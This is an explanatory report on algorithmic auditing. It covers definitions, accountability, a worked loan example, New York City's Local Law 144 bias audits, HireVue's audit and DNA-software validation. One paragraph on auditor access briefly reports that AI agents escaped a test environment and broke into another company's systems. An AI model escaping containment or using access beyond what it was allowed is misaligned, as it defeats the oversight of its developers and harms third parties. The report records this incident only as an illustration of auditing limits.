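# Algorithmic auditing as a way to hold AI developers and users to account

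## What an algorithmic audit is and how it could hold anyone to account

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, is a structured examination of an AI system, or of how an organisation handles AI, against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. The system might be a tool that ranks job applicants, a model that scores borrowers or a general-purpose chatbot. The organisation being audited is called the auditee. New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, and lawmakers elsewhere have since adopted or proposed audit requirements for the companies that build the most capable models.

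The term "algorithmic audit" covers many kinds of work. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four British regulators, defines it broadly to include checking governance documents, testing a model's outputs and inspecting its inner workings. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. The assessor must be separate from the engineers who built the system, though both may work for the same company. The assessor must also examine a particular, named thing, so a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. Finally, the work must compare that thing with a stated expectation in order to hold someone to account.

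Several other kinds of check resemble audits. A benchmark test runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and scores the outputs, usually automatically. Someone has to set a pass mark before a score of 82% can count as a pass or a fail. In a red-team exercise, testers attack the system to try to make it produce harmful or forbidden output. (Both definitions follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).) A successful attack proves that a failure can happen, but not how often ordinary users will meet it or how often would be too often. An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as usually a self-assessment, in which the organisation reflects on possible effects and trade-offs as well as measuring performance. A certificate is a formal statement that a person, product or management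 system meets a standard. An audit may lead to a certificate or to a list of failures. Auditors can use benchmark scores, red-team results and impact assessments as evidence, which is one reason people confuse them with audits.

### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a contractor or business partner does the work for the auditee. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, by reading its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the auditee. Reporters at ProPublica analysed a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants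 at higher rates than white ones. All three cases appear in Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Raji and colleagues call the audit of a company's financial statements third-party even though the company chooses and pays the auditor, whereas Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call any contractor a second party. This difference has caused disputes. Pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, marketed a study as a "third-party audit" although it had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it, and researchers protested in an open letter.

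### Origins

Auditing began with money and property. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the idea to Norman England, where royal agents listed what landholders possessed and, by the early twelfth century, the crown ran centralised audits. Modern financial auditing is based on statute, including laws such as the Securities Act of 1933 in the United States. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

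Civil-rights investigators developed a different method to detect racial discrimination in housing and jobs. Two testers, matched in everything relevant except race, ask about the same flat or apply for the same post, and the investigators compare how the landlord or employer treats them. Because investigators don't need to know how the landlord or employer reached a decision, the method also suited software whose code outsiders could not read. *Data Patching* (2026) recounts how researchers adapted it by replacing human testers with scripts, simulated accounts and controlled datasets.

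In the 2010s academics and reporters applied such methods to commercial products. ProPublica published its analysis in 2016, and Gender Shades, an academic audit of facial-analysis software, followed in 2018. NIST, the US standards agency, had tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, according to Raji and colleagues. When it did measure them, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

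### Accountability as a relation

Neither ProPublica nor the Gender Shades researchers had any formal power to make a company answer them. This matters because Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or even a journalist, and consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Openness alone is also not enough, because a company can publish everything without any particular body having the task of scrutinising it.

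An audit contributes only information to this accountability relationship. An auditor can report that a model turns down women more often than men. The company still has to explain why, and some forum has to decide whether the explanation is good enough and what to do if it is not. Bovens makes the same point about public audit offices, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

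Some forums do their own auditing. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, and found that the rankings favoured hotels paying higher commissions. The same body was then responsible for both inspection and enforcement. Most auditors of algorithms have no enforcement power, which limits what their audits achieve. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and others, and found that results such as a product recall, a redesign or a change of policy were fairly uncommon.

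The people an algorithm affects are in an even weaker position. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds them to Bovens's pair as a third party, whose claims often gain formal force only through the courts.

### The working parts, followed through one lender

Audits need a good deal of supporting structure to give a forum information it can act on. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes outside AI, including schemes for nursing homes, organic food and children's products, and sorted their design choices under five headings. Dividing those choices slightly more finely gives seven parts: scope, criterion, access, auditor, payment, report and consequence.

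A hypothetical lender received 10,000 loan applications, half from men and half from women. A credit-scoring model recommended a decision on each, and loan officers could overrule it. The model recommended approval for 50% of the men and 42% of the women. After the officers reviewed the files, 48% of the men and 36% of the women got loans.

The scope of an audit determines which system, stage of the decision, period and effects the auditor examines. An auditor who examines only the model compares 42 with 50 and gets a ratio of 0.84. An auditor who examines the whole decision compares 36 with 48 and gets 0.75. Both calculations are correct, but only the second reflects what the loan officers did. Using mortgages as an example, the DRCF similarly says that a regulator cares about the overall process, including human review, as well as the algorithm.

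Whether 0.84 or 0.75 is acceptable depends on the criterion, which is the rule, threshold or standard the auditor uses to judge the evidence. If the auditor uses the four-fifths rule from American hiring practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, the model passes at 0.84 and the whole process fails at 0.75. The lender may object that the men and women who applied differed in income and debt, and that a fair test would compare applicants of equal risk. That is a serious objection, and the auditor cannot settle it by calculating more carefully. Someone has to choose the criterion, preferably before the results are known. A vague criterion is worse than a disputed one, because almost anything passes if the lender's only duty is to "consider" fairness. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found wording of this kind in a US standard for auditing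 DNA-analysis software, where it allowed laboratories to comply with little or no testing. The DRCF's view is that an audit without agreed standards can give advice but not assurance.

The auditor then needs access to the evidence. Suppose the lender hands over 100 files, 50 from each sex, and the sample shows the true gap of 12 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 19 points either way, so the auditor cannot rule out a gap of zero. If the auditor gets all 10,000 files and treats them as a sample of how the process behaves, the margin falls to about 2 points.

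More files do not help if the lender has falsified them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated both problems. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and built automated auditors to estimate how differently each one treated two groups. More data and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's internals did. But that access was decisive in another experiment, where the simulated developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. These were small models on synthetic data, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a real lender. The results are still a reason to ask what an auditor is trying to detect before arguing about how much access to grant.

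Auditors' access can be limited even after a serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research carried out the only external investigation, in which three people worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

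Even if the lender's files are complete and genuine, the auditor can still misread them. For example, the records might leave out everyone who gave up after seeing an unattractive online quote. A capable statistician new to lending might not ask about those people, as someone who knows consumer credit would. The DRCF found that, outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, auditors can enter the market without any assurance of their quality.

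Payment can affect what even a competent auditor is willing to write. The lender chose this auditor, pays the fee, and can choose another next year. Even if nobody lies, the auditor may agree that the loan officers fall outside the scope. Raji and colleagues warn that a nominally third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one when the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and little is required afterwards.

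Other people learn only what is reported about an audit. Our lender could put "independently audited for fairness" on its website, quote the 0.84, and keep the finding about its loan officers confidential. HireVue drew criticism for misrepresenting ORCAA's results and for making readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the report. Critics call it audit-washing when a company claims credit this way for a weak or poorly specified audit.

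Even if a full report, including the 0.75, reaches the financial regulator, it still has to lead to a consequence. The regulator might demand an explanation and order changes, or it might lack the power or staff to do either. The women the lender turned down may never hear of the audit, and people in the field told the DRCF that those affected often have no means of redress. A delayed report may also describe a model that the lender has already replaced.

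### Two disputed choices

Researchers disagree about whether audits should examine single systems or whole companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for whole companies, at least for developers of the most capable models. They say that risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, and that a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. The lender's loan officers are a small-scale example of this concern. Raji and colleagues instead want precise scopes, tied to existing law where possible, because vague mandates produce results that nobody can enforce. *Algorithmic Accountability* (AI Now Institute, 2023) reports that Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, said she would never take on "auditing Facebook" because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

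The other dispute is whether auditing needs to be a profession, with training, certified practitioners, shared standards and a body that can discipline bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors". Older fields offer some support. In the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared, accreditation existed wherever the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor. AI has little of this so far. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. However, about two-thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the figure reflects a young research field more than working practice. Professionalising could also exclude useful outsiders. ProPublica's reporters had no accreditation, and a regime that reserved access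 for licensed auditors might have kept people like them out.

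## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools: the calculation and the record

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. When enforcement began in July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. The law calls for a bias audit, a statistical comparison of how a tool treats demographic groups. The audit is narrow, covering one kind of tool and one kind of harm, and the arithmetic fits on a page. Employers must publish the results, so researchers and state officials have been able to check what the law produced.

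### Which tools count, and who commissions the audit

The statute, reproduced as *NYC Local Law 144* in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

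Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two firms lease the same model for scoring résumés. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and gives interviews and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives interviews 40% and the score 30%, so it does not. Each firm decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and someone who applied to both could not tell which one does.

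The law covers early screening that decides who gets an interview, as well as final hiring decisions. It does not cover searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must also be linked to the city, such as through an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

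The employer or employment agency must make sure the tool is audited. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, although it may arrange an audit and pass the result to its customers. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this mainly to jurisdiction, because the city can regulate employers within its borders but the companies that build the tools are mostly elsewhere. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An audit is valid for one year.

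### The two impact ratios

For a tool that sorts candidates into those who go forward and those who do not, the auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who went forward. The auditor then divides:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Many tools only produce scores, and the employer decides how high a score is high enough. For these the auditor finds the median score of everyone the tool assessed, works out what share of each group scored above it (the scoring rate), and divides again:

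*impact ratio = share of the group above the median ÷ share of the highest-scoring group above the median*

The auditor does this separately for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories taken from federal employment reporting, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race. A full audit therefore has 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and still report that group's numbers.

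DCWP included two worked examples in its rule. In the first, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. Some ratios are lower when applicants are grouped by both race and sex. Compared with white men, Black men have a ratio of 0.81 and Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. But the data include only 17 Native American women, of whom the tool advanced seven. Advancing one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

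The second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82. Among the combined categories, 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

American enforcement agencies would generally treat a ratio of 0.33 as evidence of adverse impact, because it is far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can try to justify a ratio below 0.8, and may still face a claim if its ratio is above that.

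Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no passing threshold. DCWP confirms that the law does not require employers to take any particular action in response to their results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied as fully as one that publishes 0.99, though both must still obey the separate laws against discrimination. Birhane and colleagues define an audit more strictly, as a comparison of a system with a stated expectation. By that definition, the law requires something closer to disclosure than to an audit.

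### What employers publish, what candidates learn and what a breach costs

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and must keep this information online for six months after last using the tool. Nobody has to send the summary to the city, and DCWP has no public register of audits.

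Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that a tool will assess them, and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The statute requires the notice to let candidates request an alternative selection process, but DCWP's rule adds that the employer need not provide one. If the employer refuses, a candidate who objects to the tool can decide not to apply.

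The New York City Administrative Code's *Penalties* sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, give a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day. They also note that the law does not make clear whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. The law creates no new right for applicants to sue, but it does not affect their existing rights.

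This design relies on publicity. According to the reasoning Groves and colleagues describe, job-seekers will make informed choices, employers will worry about their reputations, and a market for audits will spread better practice. For that to happen, the published figures must be informative about the employer that posts them, and people must be able to find them.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

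A published ratio may describe mostly other companies. Suppose employers A and B use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 90 of 900 (10%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 140 of 1,000 (14.0%) | 138 of 1,000 (13.8%) | 0.99 |

At A, women do much worse than men, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about four times in 1,000. Women do slightly better than men at B, and because B supplies nine-tenths of the data, this small gap almost exactly offsets the large one at A, so the pooled audit shows a figure of 0.99.

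DCWP's rule lets A rely on that figure as long as A gave its own data to the auditor. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a statistically significant audit, may still choose a pooled one. The rule does not set a minimum share for the employer's own data or require the auditor to break the results down by employer. DCWP adds that the employers in the pool do not have to be hiring for the same type of position, so a single ratio can mix warehouse staff with software engineers.

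Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at none of the employers. Suppose C selects half of its applicants, 400 of 800 men and 100 of 200 women, while D selects a tenth, 20 of 200 men and 80 of 800 women. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but the pooled rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43. This happens because more women than men applied to D, which rejects most of its applicants. Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox.

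Pooling is reasonable to allow because a small employer may hire too few people for its own ratios to mean much, and a pooled audit gives some idea of how the tool behaves across the employers that use it. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the tool than to an applicant who wants to know about employer A, though the applicant will find the audit on A's website.

### What the calculation leaves out

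Neither formula measures validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A lottery would give every large group a ratio close to 1 and would be useless to the employer. But a low ratio may reflect a real requirement of the work, which is why federal practice lets employers justify it. An auditor would need evidence about job performance to tell these cases apart, and Local Law 144 does not require any.

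The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. They omit age and disability, although American law prohibits discrimination on both grounds and critics of hiring software have long worried about it. An auditor may examine more than the minimum if a client is willing to pay for the extra work.

The formula for scores also doesn't account for how the employer uses them. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25. Employers set very different cut-offs, so the median will often be far from the score an applicant needs.

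Some applicants do not state their sex or race. DCWP forbids auditors to guess these details or infer them with software, so the calculation leaves these applicants out, and the summary only has to say how many there were. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues calculated how much this could affect a group's selection rate. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

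DCWP's first worked example shows how much applicants of unknown sex or race could change the ratio. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and there were 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44% to 27% and the ratio to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. These are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues say of their own bounds, but they mean that a published ratio of 0.84 offers little reassurance.

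### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues checked whether job-seekers could find evidence of compliance. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The study does not show that the 95% of employers for which the students found no audit broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may use one but have decided that its score does not outweigh their other criteria. An employer may also be unaware of the law, have commissioned an audit without publishing it, or have posted one where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no evidence of compliance and lack the information to say whether the law applied. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a rate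 of violation from the number of employers that comply openly.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit: a ratio below 0.8 could draw the EEOC's attention or a private lawsuit, and the resulting costs could be much larger than the city's fines. No federal body has promised leniency to employers that publish under a local law. A cautious employer might well prefer to read the definition narrowly, and nobody outside the company has a formal way to challenge that reading.

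Some employers seem to have stopped using the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the tools. The law requires no comparable figures for human recruiters, so they can't be compared with the tools.

The interviews by Groves and colleagues help to explain the low numbers. Between July and December 2023 they spoke to 16 experts and practitioners working within the new regime, after sending 42 invitations. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors who found clients found it very hard to get data from employers and vendors. The auditors also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and played four different roles, offering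 different services.

The sample is small and leans towards people who were willing to talk. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the debate through their organisations, which submitted comments on the draft rule. But the published rule supports their claim that the definition was narrowed. The statute says "substantially assist", which DCWP later turned into a test of whether the score outweighs every other criterion.

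### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. There was no central register, so the search took six researchers hundreds of hours. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a copy. The 44 reports they collected covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions, conducted by 11 auditing firms. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies appeared in the reports.

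In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

The earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Most of the difference between that result and these figures probably comes from what each team counted. An audit can have 20 or more ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did. This is only a rough check, because real ratios are not independent and the two samples differ, but it is a reason not to read the 53% as the share of tools that discriminate. Some low ratios will also come from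 very small groups, like the 17 women in DCWP's example.

Missing data could, however, hide low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28%. The published audits therefore don't establish whether the tools are biased.

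The ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for instance because some excluded a very small group. Two companies' ratios may therefore have been calculated differently.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records, and the type of data was unclear in the rest. DCWP set no requirements for test data, and auditors' practices varied widely. In some cases the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so the ratios will tend towards 1 however the real tool scores applicants.

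JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's tools, carried out by DCI Consulting Group, that appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The rule permits this overlap, which can result from pooling employers' data, but Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause in every case. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, was in the audit on its website.

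Some companies made strong claims on this basis. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of the influence of "any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Because the law sets no pass mark, auditors can invent their own, which makes this sort of audit-washing easy.

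The researchers also found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. In the other 12 cases, employers may have breached the annual requirement or stopped using the tool, which is another instance of null compliance. The researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits. Employers must publish that date, so this gap is not just a matter of interpretation.

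### How the city enforced the law

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. In June of that year, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in either AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

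The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential problems. They also found that DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

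The 17 are potential violations, and no tribunal has ruled on them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. (Both work for DCI, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.) They add that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The state's auditors therefore found the 17 among employers that had published something and appeared to be complying. The comparison does not show what was happening at companies that had published nothing.

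Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report, notes that DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period. To see why there might be so few, the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline as if to complain. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

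A working helpline would have solved only part of the problem, because DCWP asks people who complain to supply the name and type of the tool. An applicant whose employer gave no notice, the most basic violation, will rarely know that the employer used a tool, let alone what it was called.

In its reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because it had hardly looked for violations and the complaints it relied on were being misdirected. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaints and better reviews of audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations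 the state had found.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office held that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The law's text supports the Comptroller at least on going to court, because it lets the city's lawyers bring any appropriate action to correct a violation and does not mention a complaint.

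The agency has changed since then. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the city expanded the agency's budget and staff and added a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP to receive complaints and recommend action, though it could not impose penalties itself. These steps add capacity and declare an intention, but cases brought under Local Law 144 would be better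 evidence that employers now risk consequences for ignoring it.

### What the law achieved, and what a better agency could fix

Until 2023, an outsider who wanted to know how a commercial hiring tool treated different groups usually had to wait for a lawsuit or a leak. The law has made some of this information public, and Gerchick and colleagues have put results from 116 audits, despite their flaws, into an open dataset. Wright and colleagues, though largely critical of the law, call it "promising" and credit it with creating a market for auditors and adding to public knowledge of the tools. The publication requirement also exposed the enforcement failures, since the state's auditors could check DCWP's work on 32 companies only because those companies had posted their audits.

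Much of what went wrong can also be blamed on the agency. With enough staff and some technical help, but no new law, DCWP could read every audit it can find, ask for the missing dates, question test data that came from a random number generator and repair its complaints line. DCWP also wrote the rule on pooling and the narrow test for which tools are covered, so it could presumably revise both through the same process of public comment. Requiring each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones would deal with the case of employer A.

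Other defects are in the statute, which has no threshold, no duty to act on a bad result and no requirement to consider age or disability. Changing those would probably take a council vote. A threshold that made employers stop using any tool with a ratio below 0.8 would give them even more reason to decide that their tools were out of scope, or to choose the data that gave the best ratio. The council would therefore first have to stop employers from deciding scope themselves, for instance by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to declare it.

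## Why a system can pass its audit and still do harm

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for its bias audits. Adding one would help, but audits with a pass mark can also give false comfort. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, compare audit-washing to greenwashing. They say an audit is reliable only if it is clear who conducts it, what they examine, why (to check a legal rule, say, or a broader ethical aim) and by which standards. A reader can't learn any of this from the words "independently audited" on a website.

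### A scope that leaves things out

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Algorithms analysed recorded interview answers and performance in games, then scored candidates in eight areas such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

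ORCAA wrote in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that its review of HireVue was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales or performance reviews. It also took HireVue's word for which fixes the company had made.

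HireVue's press release on the audit (2021) quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". It did not mention the custom assessments or the unchecked fixes.

It is less clear that HireVue chose the scope to protect itself. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the company had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case to keep the discussion concrete. She said they chose one with "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates take. ORCAA's report partly supports her account, since it says ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case. But this means ORCAA wanted a hard case rather than a typical one, which contradicts the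 description "representative". Cathy O'Neil declined to comment. On this evidence, the narrow scope was defensible, but HireVue's claims about what the audit showed were not.

O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason companies don't hire her is fear of losing "plausible deniability". Lawyers tell her that a company will have lost it if she finds a problem the company can't fix. A company with that worry will prefer an audit of the product it is surest about to a wider one.

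The audit was also shallow. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, objects that ORCAA relied on documents and conversations and did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. (Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited access.) He contrasts this with the audit of Pymetrics, in which researchers from Northeastern University examined data and source code for seven models, some chosen at random, without telling Pymetrics in advance what the examination would involve. Yet this is the company-funded study that researchers protested against in an open letter, so an audit can evidently examine a system thoroughly and still raise doubts about its independence. Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, which trains AI auditors, would not call either study an audit. He described such work as "a consulting gig" to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring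 tech really mean* (2022).

### A number that stands in for the harm

Even within its chosen scope, an audit may measure something only loosely related to the harm. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a human scorer because they had too little content for the algorithm. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them. According to ORCAA, this closed the gap.

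The change closed the gap in how often the software set videos aside. Its effect on a candidate's chance of getting the job depends on whether the algorithm judges a three-word answer more harshly than a human reviewer would have. ORCAA's report doesn't compare the two.

ORCAA also found that the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given. That match is useful if the reviewers are fair, but if they mark people down for an unfamiliar accent, software that copies them perfectly will too. HireVue was still studying the effect of accents when ORCAA wrote its report.

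### The audits of DNA software

Audits of forensic software have the same weakness, and there the consequence can be a prison sentence. When several people have left DNA on an object, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to work out whether a suspect was one of them. The program compares two explanations, for example that the suspect and two strangers left the DNA, or that three strangers did. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

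*likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if the suspect did not*

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. A ratio below 1 means the data are more probable if the suspect did not contribute. Before running the program, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the result.

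The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. A laboratory must test the program on samples of known origin before using it in real cases. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. They compared five with ASB 018, a standard that a board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. The board follows the American National Standards Institute's rules on openness and balance, which gives its standards some authority in court.

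The five reports came from a public repository and all concerned STRmix. Two were from New York City and the others from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland, dated from 2016 to 2024. One researcher turned every "shall" in the standard that applied to a laboratory's own tests into a question, and chose the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. For example, the standard calls for "sufficient studies", so a report could pass with two samples that varied in some relevant way. All five reports met every requirement on this reading. The team then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what the tests were supposed to achieve, and looked for gaps.

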